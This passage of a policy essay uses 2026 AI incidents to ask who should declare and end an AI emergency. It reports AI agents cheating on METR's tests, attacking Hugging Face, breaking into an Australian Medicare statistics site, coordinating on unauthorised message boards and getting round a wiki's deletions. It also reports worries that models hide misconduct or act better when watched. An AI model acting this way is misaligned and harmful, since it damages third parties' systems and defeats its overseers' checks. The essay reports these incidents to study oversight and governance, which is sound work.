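Suppose a statute required a developer to stop training a model once its horizon passed 50 hours. On METR's usual method, the whole interval is below the limit. If the cheating counts as success, the model is far above it. If METR leaves the cheating out, the best estimate is above the limit, but the interval extends well below it. A developer and a regulator could therefore honestly disagree, from the same test results, about whether the law required training to stop.

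Legislators could specify in the statute how to count cheating, but they would have to decide what they want to measure. A company that wants to give the model two weeks of programming work should count cheating as failure, because it has no use for faked work. A government that fears an escape might count it as success, because getting round the limits of a test is close to escaping. For example, agents that were trying to cheat on a test attacked Hugging Face. But copying a hidden answer may be much easier than doing 270 hours of honest work, so the highest figure probably exaggerates what the model could do.

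METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. So METR could reach a judgment without a reliable measurement, but it needed the developer's help.

METR also gave a reason to be careful with triggers that count bad behaviour. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they might have learned to hide their misconduct. A fall in violations could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at avoiding detection. Training models to stay below a legal limit on violations might make it even harder to tell which.

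Schmitt was right to the extent that no number fixed in advance could have settled how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was. But METR didn't need sovereign authority to handle the uncertainty. It published the conflicting figures and explained why it distrusted them, so others could challenge its conclusion. In a statute, a figure like the time horizon would be more useful as a reason to investigate than as an automatic trigger for an emergency. For example, a horizon above 50 hours on any of the three methods could require the developer to show its evidence to a regulator.

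METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

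- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using a message board. They advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After another alert, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired it. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
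- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It didn't know which model was responsible. It had also informed law enforcement.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, which at first seemed unrelated.
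- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their evidence and made the connection.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models had carried out the attack. The victim had noticed it, and the developer had identified the source. Neither company's account mentions a government agency doing either.

This counts against Posner and Vermeule's assumption about knowledge, though American intelligence agencies may have known more than they disclosed. The attack doesn't support deferring to developers either. OpenAI had the records but did not connect its agents to the attack until nine days after the break-in began, four days after the victim had made it public.

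OpenAI had received several warnings. Staff knew about a message board in late May and again on 27 June, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know that it existed or why it mattered. People at the company had not combined the information that could have let them recognise the danger. If a government had asked OpenAI at the beginning of July whether it had an emergency, the company might have sincerely but wrongly answered no.

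A simple rule might have done better than these experts. If OpenAI had required staff to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, it would have had to act in late May, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI later accepted that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. This is good evidence for triggers written in advance, though it's easy to write the right rule once one knows which warning was important. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts came to nothing, and it would soon drop a rule that stopped every test each week.

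Hugging Face's investigation also shows that an agency that wanted to judge for itself would need an AI model it could run on its own computers. With AI, the company took hours instead of days to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. But the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company switched to a model it could run itself. A government that depended on developers' models could be unable to investigate an emergency because of the same kind of safeguards.

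### What outsiders could find out

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had taken part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

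In July OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The difference matters for predicting what the agents might do next, since hiding the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to tamper with the scoring.

This supports Dyzenhaus's view that an independent person should examine the reasons for official decisions. Outsiders with the records could correct the best-informed party. But the three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and OpenAI chose the range of dates they could examine. They could not check how the company had handled the warnings, which is what a judge would most want to know. Their report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. That was too late to help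 decide whether to declare an emergency, though the report could have helped decide whether one should continue.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Outsiders cannot get this knowledge from any theory of emergency power, so a legislature would have to give them a right of access before the emergency.

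Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without any access. In spring and summer 2026, OpenAI's agents were also using a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June and that one agent posted a way around the deletions for the other agents. Independent researchers later documented the activity. They noticed that it stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that the company had probably known about it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after the press reported it. The moderators could see the strange pages, but they could hardly have known what the agents were doing elsewhere.

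### The email about Medicare

In Australia, the victim did not notice the break-in. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. It couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, and accessed files that were not public. The site holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

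About fourteen weeks passed before the public learned of this. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the delay from government documents. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

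At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He now thought it better to warn people even with partial information. OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

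OpenAI had an understandable reason for waiting, and many officials would have done the same, but it applied one standard of proof to two different acts. It needed only a reasonable suspicion to tell Services Australia that something might have happened, and more certainty to make a public statement about the cause. If a law treats a warning like a declaration, the people who know first will keep quiet until they are sure.

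The executive acted quickly but lacked relevant knowledge. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline at 6 p.m. that day, 34 minutes after it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Its staff rated the impact as "low". They may well have been right about the damage to Medicare, but they were less well placed to judge the significance of a program breaking into a government system without being told to. Services Australia had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a ministerial adviser asked whether it had.

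The government also repeated what the company had told it. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, and a briefing for ministers on 18 September said the same. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the agent had accessed credentials, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The company may have learned this only after sending the email. But a court that deferred to the ministers on 18 September would have been relying on OpenAI's first email.

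### Reporting deadlines

A law could require developers to report sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the public doesn't see them.

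If Australia had had a five-day rule that covered the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, rather than doing so on 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI became aware of the incident, because the deadline only starts then. For a developer that doesn't look for incidents, it never starts. A better rule would also require developers to search their records regularly, though this is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search in the autumn and had informed over 100 organisations about incidents.

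The Next Web points out that the wiki posts don't fit the code's categories well, because they caused no obvious damage and exposed no secrets. But agents that find ways to communicate when they should be working alone may be an important warning. OpenAI says that developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is true of the wiki posts, but the Medicare incident was a break-in, and it was clear without a new standard that the website's owner should be told.

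### Nuclear plants, epidemics and the EU's scientific panel

Other technical emergencies involve knowledge that the public lacks. Governments have decided in different ways who makes the technical finding and who declares the emergency.

At an American nuclear plant, the operator classifies an event at one of four levels, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency", by comparing readings and damage with a list that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved beforehand. Once the signs are available, the operator has fifteen minutes to declare the level and then another fifteen to notify state and local officials. Those officials, not the company, decide whether to evacuate people, so declaring an emergency gives the operator no power over people living nearby.

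The list is a good argument against Schmitt, since engineers can write down years in advance what counts as an emergency. But the drafters accepted that they couldn't foresee everything, so they also let the operator's emergency director use their own judgment to declare an emergency if something happens that the list doesn't cover. Instrument readings can also mislead. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak.

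An AI developer could work from a similar list. It might include an agent that reaches the internet without permission and, as a more serious event, an agent running on servers outside the company's control. In the invented emergency, the company finds agents of the second kind at hour 0. Nuclear rules would require it to declare the event within 15 minutes, but in the example it has only an estimate of the danger twelve hours later. After the declaration, a public official would decide whether to cut off the hospitals' machines. The list would be less helpful on day 75, when no reading could show that the last agent had gone.

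Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of a potentially serious outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it. An emergency committee of experts then advises on the facts, but the Director-General alone makes the formal finding that there is a "public health emergency of international concern" and declares it. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached agreement, with nine members against and six in favour.

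Schmitt might have approved of one man deciding when the experts couldn't, but the Director-General holds this power because governments agreed to a rule that gives it to him. His judgment is also easier to trust because the declaration mostly lets him issue recommendations that countries may ignore. The system has a weakness that also applies to AI, which is that the Director-General depends heavily on the affected government's reports, just as ministers depended on OpenAI's email. That government may fear losing trade and tourists if it reports an outbreak.

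The EU's AI Act lets independent experts warn of a dangerous AI model but leaves the binding decision to the European Commission. A scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at European level, and it must give its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to investigate, and it can eventually require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

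The panel is less likely than a developer to play down a danger for commercial reasons, but it has less access to the evidence. If it needs a developer's private records, it can ask the Commission to request them, and the Commission may refuse. A panel in this position could not have seen OpenAI's internal warnings in May or June. It might have raised an alert when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but it would not have known whose model to name.

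### What record would settle the question

People usually judge those who raise alarms by the few cases that become famous. OpenAI's staff now look careless for letting the test continue on 27 June, but we can't tell from this one decision whether they were poor judges in general. We would also need to know how many harmless alerts they had correctly dismissed, how many real dangers they had caught and how often they had stopped a test unnecessarily.

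Emergencies are rare, so even a good judge of danger will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 suspicious incidents occur in a year and 10 of them are real emergencies. An agency recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly raises the alarm over 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only about 15% of its 59 alarms are correct, and newspapers would probably accuse it of overreacting. But if missing an emergency does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the agency is well worth having, because missing those 9 emergencies would do as much harm as 900 false alarms, and it raises only about 50.

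Regulators could start building such a record from small incidents. They could give the same raw alerts to a developer's safety staff, a government agency and an outside group such as METR. Each would write down how likely serious harm was and whether it would stop the system, before seeing the others' answers. Investigators could later compare the answers with the logs. They would also check how well a simple rule would have done, such as stopping every agent that reaches the internet without permission. OpenAI's search could supply many of the cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025.

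The results could favour different theories:

- If the government agency judged the alerts better than everyone else, Posner and Vermeule would have the evidence about knowledge that they now lack.
- If a simple rule did as well as the experts, legislators could put more trust in written triggers, as the American bills need them to.
- If outside reviewers regularly found mistakes in the others' reasons, that would support the kind of independent review that Dyzenhaus wants.
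- Schmitt's claim would look stronger if every rule did badly and people still disagreed, even with all the logs in front of them, about which incidents had been emergencies.

A short record would prove little, because an agency that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of getting ten cases in a row right. Small incidents will also reveal more about false alarms than about the ability to recognise a catastrophe, since there will be many false alarms and, with luck, no catastrophes. When officials stop a system early, investigators could sometimes learn what it would have done by rerunning the model in a sealed simulation, though a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it did before it was stopped.

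## Whether dividing the decision prevents abuse and what it costs in time

Even if a country knew who was best at judging dangerous AI systems, it would still have to decide whether to let that person or institution act alone. Rossiter expected divided authority to restrain abuse, whereas Posner and Vermeule expect it mainly to cause delay. Schmitt would expect the division to fail as soon as someone who commands soldiers ignored it.

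Economists and political scientists who have compared emergency powers across many countries have mostly studied what happens when governments have or use them. Only a few of their results concern dividing the decision.

### Emergency powers and natural disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, asked whether governments with more emergency powers save more lives in disasters such as earthquakes, floods and epidemics. They studied 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using only years in which a disaster affected at least one inhabitant in a thousand. They scored each constitution on six features. Three concern how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve it and which grounds are allowed. The other three are whether an emergency lets the government dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the press.

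They then compared the death tolls, allowing for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government. More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more powers. In their main estimate, a score for powers that was one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. The ease of declaring an emergency made no significant difference to deaths overall.

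Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But the pattern was no stronger in years when a government had actually declared an emergency. If the extra powers were causing the deaths, the harm should appear mainly when those powers were in force, though the estimates for those years are imprecise. The result also rests on comparisons between countries. The model accounts for about 80% of the differences between them but only about 4% of the variation within a country from year to year. Bjørnskov and Voigt treat the disasters as close to random and read their estimates as causal. But constitutions aren't distributed randomly across countries, and a state that gives its rulers sweeping powers may also inspect its buildings badly, which would increase deaths in an earthquake.

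The need for approval is the feature closest to Rossiter's rule. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, slightly fewer people died where a declaration needed less approval. This weakly supports Posner and Vermeule, but it is significant only at the 10% level, and with so many features and types of disaster to test, a few such results would be expected by chance.

Even if requiring approval doesn't reduce deaths, it might prevent needless emergencies. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when declaring is easy, but they found no such effect for political turmoil. This counts against Rossiter's view, because a president who wants to arrest his opponents is more likely to cite turmoil than a natural disaster. Rossiter could reply that a count of declarations doesn't distinguish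 justified ones from abuses. Countries whose constitutions had no emergency rules declared emergencies more often than the others, so having rules may reduce declarations even where making them stricter does not.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional if a second chamber of parliament had to approve them.

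A stricter rule gives governments more ways to break it, so the finding doesn't show that second chambers encourage abuse. Suppose two presidents each declare an emergency after asking only the lower house. Only the one whose constitution also requires the upper house's approval has acted unlawfully. The finding does show that some governments skip the extra approval when they don't expect to get it or don't want to wait. Schmitt would have predicted that, but about 87% of the declarations were lawful.

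### Do emergencies destroy democracies?

Rossiter mainly feared that temporary power would become permanent. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The paper's second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%.

The researchers measured democratic erosion using ratings by more than 3,000 experts. Their own summary, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), reports 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, the democracy eventually collapsed 86% of the time.

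The figures of 59% and 75% compare risks and don't measure how high the risk is. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The estimate changed a lot between editions with the same countries and years, which suggests that it depends on how one sets up the analysis.

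The causation could also run in several directions. A leader who is already dismantling a democracy may declare an emergency because it helps him. A failed coup may lead both to an emergency and to a purge that would have happened without the emergency. Experts may give a country a lower rating partly because it has declared an emergency. In their first edition, Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse, but we can't tell from their numbers whether an emergency is a symptom of democratic decline or a cause of it.

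*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found a similar pattern in 79 countries. Governments generally became more repressive after declaring an emergency, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks. Repression may have made people less willing to help the police, or governments may have declared emergencies where they rightly expected more attacks.

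Individual countries' histories can show the mechanism more clearly. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. In Turkey, the government used the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016 to purge judges and civil servants, close media outlets and remove elected local officials. It also campaigned to change the constitution while political activity was restricted, and since 2018 the president has been able to govern by decree without an emergency. The emergency powers very likely contributed to these changes.

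But the institute chose five countries whose democracies had already declined, so its study can't show how often emergencies lead to decline. That would require including countries that declared emergencies and recovered. This research gives a good reason to want some restraint on emergency power, but none of it compares divided decisions with undivided ones, so it can't show whether requiring a second signature provides that restraint.

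### Courts and parliaments in the pandemic

Covid came closer to a natural experiment, because most governments faced the same virus within a few months. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) reports that half of the world's national governments declared an emergency in 2020.

Ginsburg and Versteeg, in *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, challenged the idea that only the executive can respond to a sudden crisis. They surveyed more than a hundred countries in the first months of the pandemic and found that courts had insisted on correct procedure, reviewed restrictions on rights and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised ministers and passed new laws, and regional governments resisted national ones. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic* reports their argument that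 a response involving several institutions is more likely than one by the executive alone to suit local preferences, avoid discrimination and end on time.

Their survey shows that checks do not always disappear in an emergency. Early in the pandemic, Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* predicted that American courts would not block even the most intrusive measures. But in May 2020, Wisconsin's highest court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, and in November the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services.

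The survey doesn't show that countries with more active courts had better policies or fewer deaths. It counts a ruling against a curfew as a check whether or not the curfew was useful. Judges also had time to hold hearings during the pandemic, and lawyers could read published infection figures. A judge asked to rule on escaped AI agents might have only a few hours and one company's memo as evidence.

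A written constitution can seem to provide more restraint than it does. In 2025, Horváth compared the texts of 40 European constitutions in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*. He found that 38 mention emergencies, and he counted 66 separate regimes, each a set of rules for a particular kind of threat. The constitutions of Albania, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Sweden have the most detailed provisions. Denmark's has little more than a sentence that allows provisional laws when parliament can't meet.

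Hungary's place on that list shows why counting clauses can mislead. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary has been under successive and sometimes simultaneous emergencies since 2015, and its government repeatedly rewrote the emergency provisions to give itself more power. Detailed rules can result from abuse as well as protect against it. Horváth compared only constitutional texts, not how governments used them or what ordinary statutes added, so his survey can't rank the countries by safety.

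His survey suggests where an AI emergency might fit in European law. He sorts the regimes into those for war, for internal threats to the constitutional order and for natural or industrial disasters. Only 18 of the 40 constitutions have a regime that covers disasters. Three regimes, two in Portugal and one in Malta, are broad enough to cover every kind of threat. Elsewhere, a government facing runaway AI agents might have to classify them as an attack or an industrial accident, or use an ordinary statute.

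### Six hours in Seoul

A legislature's power to end an emergency was tested in South Korea in December 2024. The country's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency if he needs troops to keep order. He must notify the National Assembly, and he must lift martial law if a majority of all its members asks him to. President Yoon Suk-yeol was in a bitter dispute with the opposition, which held a majority in the Assembly and had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials.

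- **3 December, about 10:27 p.m.:** Yoon declared martial law on television, accusing his opponents of activities against the state. He had met some of his ministers for about five minutes beforehand.
- **11 p.m.:** A military decree came into force that banned all political activity, including that of the Assembly. Police were restricting access to the building. Its speaker climbed over a fence to get in, and so did the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung.
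- **Shortly before midnight:** Special forces began to arrive by helicopter. Crowds gathered outside, and parliamentary staff blocked the doors with furniture.
- **4 December, about 12:30 a.m.:** Soldiers broke windows and entered the building.
- **About 1 a.m.:** All 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to demand an end to martial law. They included 18 from Yoon's own party.
- **About 4:30 a.m.:** Yoon announced that he would lift martial law, and the cabinet approved the decision.

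The vote took place about two and a half hours after the declaration, and martial law ended about three and a half hours after the vote. It ended so soon partly because the constitution made clear to everybody what was needed to end it. A majority of the Assembly's 300 members, or 151 votes, was enough, and Yoon could not veto the result or, unlike the German president under Article 48, dissolve parliament before it voted. Once the vote had passed, any officer could see that the president had to lift martial law.

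Schmitt could answer that the vote happened only because the soldiers let it happen. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the public, parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. If the troops had cleared the chamber at 12:45 a.m., the rule might have made no difference that night. This is a fair point, but Yoon depended on the soldiers too. He had issued what Schmitt would call a decision, and many of the people he needed to carry it out did so halfheartedly. Laws affect that kind of hesitation, because an officer ordered to drag legislators out of a building has reason to ask whether he will go to prison for it.

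The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, with 204 votes, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The judges ruled that the situation had not met the constitution's conditions for martial law and that he had broken the required procedure. So they reviewed whether there had been an emergency, a question that Posner and Vermeule would leave to the executive. In February 2026, a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, and he appealed.

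One success can't establish how often this power works. The legislators lived close enough to come at night, the opposition controlled the Assembly, and almost nobody outside the president's circle believed there was an emergency. If North Korea had shelled Seoul that afternoon, the 18 members of Yoon's party might have stayed at home, and many opposition members might have voted with him. The Korean vote is good evidence that a legislature can stop a flagrant abuse quickly, but weak evidence that it would judge correctly when the danger is in doubt.

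### A weekend with three signatures

In March 2023, American law required several bodies to agree before the government could use an emergency power, and they did so within a weekend. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March and were trying to withdraw far more on Friday when California's regulator closed it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer and must handle a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least. Most of the money in Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. Officials feared that companies would be unable to pay their staff and that customers of other banks would panic.

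The law has an exception for systemic risk, meaning a danger to the financial system as a whole. It requires written recommendations from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The Treasury Secretary must then determine, in consultation with the President, that the normal method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the exception would reduce the harm. Both boards voted unanimously to recommend the exception, and by Sunday evening, 12 March, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had approved it for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. Depositors had access to all their money on Monday.

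This counts against the claim that dividing a decision must make it too slow. But the officials had advantages that a new AI agency would lack. Congress had created the procedure in 1991, and several of the institutions had used it in the 2008 crisis. Each institution had its own staff who understood banks. Everyone also accepted the same deadline, because the banks would open on Monday morning. Closing the bank on Friday had already stopped withdrawals there, so the most urgent step did not have to wait for the three bodies.

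It's less clear that the division improved the decision. Nobody refused, so we can't tell from this case whether any of the three would have stopped a bad proposal. All of them were looking at the same run on the same weekend. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had been too slow to make Silicon Valley Bank fix its problems. Some economists thought the rescue would encourage rich depositors to be careless in future. Posner and Vermeule might say that the boards deferred to a consensus among frightened officials. Even so, three bodies had to put their names to a recommendation or a finding, and Congress's auditors had to review it afterwards.

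The FDIC also helped to authorise the exception and then used it, which breaks Rossiter's rule. But it needed the consent of the other two. A country can therefore let the experts who will use a power help declare the emergency, as long as they can't declare it alone.

### What happens if nobody votes

Whether a legislature has to approve an emergency or stop one determines what happens when legislators are absent, divided or afraid. Each absence makes an emergency harder to continue if it lapses without the legislature's approval, but helps the government if the emergency continues until the legislature stops it.

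South Korea's rule on martial law requires the legislature to act to stop it. That gave Yoon a motive to keep members out, because 150 of them were too few to end martial law. If martial law had instead lapsed after, say, 24 hours without the Assembly's consent, he would have needed members inside to vote for extending it, and using soldiers to block the doors would have prevented that vote.

A rule that emergency powers lapse has the opposite weakness. A real enemy that prevents the legislature from meeting also ends the government's emergency powers. AI agents that cut communications might do this without intending to. Drafters can reduce the risk by allowing remote votes or one short extension if too few members can be reached, but a president who wants an extension could then exaggerate the difficulty of reaching them.

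Under the American National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues unless somebody stops it, and the president can veto a resolution by Congress to end it. After President Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a border wall, the House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. He vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds, and the emergency continued.

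If everyone votes, a president whose emergency needs approval must have the votes of 218 representatives and half the Senate, with the Vice President breaking the tie. Under the current Act, he can keep his emergency with either 146 representatives or 34 senators. Requiring approval would therefore restrain him more than a new procedure for asking Congress to stop him.

Voigt argues that citizens and politicians overreact to rare and frightening events, and that emergency rules adopted in calm times can bind both. This is a reason to settle the default before a crisis. A legislator who would not dare to vote against an emergency two days after a disaster may be willing, in an ordinary year, to vote for a law that makes all emergencies lapse after a month.

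On day 75 of the invented emergency, when neither side can prove its case, the default alone may determine whether the hospitals get their machines back.

### Three certifiers

Dividing the finding of facts among people who must all agree also makes false alarms rarer but missed dangers more common. Suppose that three certifiers judge whether an AI incident is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown. Each raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless incidents and misses 20% of real dangers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will raise a false alarm in only 0.1% of harmless incidents (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But all three will recognise a real danger only 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so a rule that required them all to agree would miss 48.8% of real dangers.

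| Who must agree | False alarms | Missed dangers | Missed dangers with partly shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier, acting alone | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Requiring two of three certifiers to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed emergencies than relying on one. Requiring all three to agree protects very well against false alarms but misses almost half of the real emergencies. So Rossiter can't simply say that requiring more signatures is safer, and Posner and Vermeule can't say that every extra judge makes the government slower to recognise danger.

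How many certifiers should have to agree depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Take again a year with 1,000 suspicious incidents, of which 10 are real emergencies. If two of the three certifiers must agree, they would miss about one emergency and raise about 28 false alarms. If all three must agree, they would miss about five and raise only one false alarm. If any one is enough, they would miss hardly any but raise about 268 false alarms. On these figures, requiring all three is best only if a missed emergency does less than about 7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Requiring two is best from there up to about 250 times, and above that it's better to let any one act.

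All this assumes that the certifiers err independently. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer's data contain no sign of trouble in 10% of real dangers, so every certifier misses them. In the remaining cases the certifiers still err independently, and each still misses 20% of dangers overall. If any one certifier can act, the miss rate rises from 0.8% to 10.1%, because the two extra certifiers can't find what isn't in the data. If two out of three must agree, the miss rate is 13.1%, which is still better than with one certifier. If all three simply repeat the developer's conclusion, every rule gives 10% false alarms and 20% misses, the same as a single certifier.

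The certifiers therefore need different sources of evidence. One might work from the developer's logs, another from its own tests, and a third from reports by the companies whose servers the agents have entered. They would still share some errors, such as a mistaken belief about what AI models can do.

The number of certifiers who must agree also affects how quickly a shutdown can be ordered. Suppose three certifiers need one, two and six hours to reach a view. A shutdown can be ordered after one hour if any one of them is enough, after two hours if two must agree, and after six if all three must. If the agents double every hour, there will be 2, 4 or 64 times as many by then as at the start. Requiring two out of three means the government never has to wait for the slowest certifier, who may be asleep or on a plane.

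### When a danger spreads in hours

None of the cross-national studies can measure the harm done by an hour's delay, because they count deaths or rate democracies by the year. Bjørnskov and Voigt's data include sudden disasters, and for earthquakes and floods some of their estimates point to more deaths where declaring an emergency is easy. But rescuers usually start digging under ordinary law, without waiting for a declaration, whereas in the invented emergency the machines stay on until someone with authority orders them off.

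The two cases decided under time pressure are more informative, though neither involved anything like an AI system. The Korean Assembly took two and a half hours to vote, and in that time agents that double every hour would multiply almost sixfold. A weekend, as in March 2023, would be far too long, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in about a weekend. A legislature that must approve the first shutdown will probably act too late, even if its members are as determined as the Koreans were.

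Abuse usually takes longer. A president can arrest opponents in a night, but the purges in Turkey and the decrees in Hungary needed months or years of emergency power. One can therefore accept Posner and Vermeule's argument for the first hours and Rossiter's for what comes later. A law could let any one of the three certifiers order the machines shut down for 24 hours. The order would lapse after that unless two of them confirmed it, and after two weeks unless the legislature approved it.

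A certifier could abuse this by issuing a new 24-hour order every day, much as the South African police could rearrest a prisoner on the ninety-first day. The law would have to forbid a second order on the same evidence. For hospital machines, where a shutdown can do irreversible harm, it might require two certifiers from the start, even though this would take the extra hour.

A government can test whether officials could keep to such a timetable. It could call the certifiers at three in the morning with a simulated incident, leave one of them unreachable, give the others an inaccurate memo, and record how long they take and what they decide. The exercise would measure delay better than any of the studies above. It would reveal much less about abuse, because officials in a drill know that they won't keep the power.
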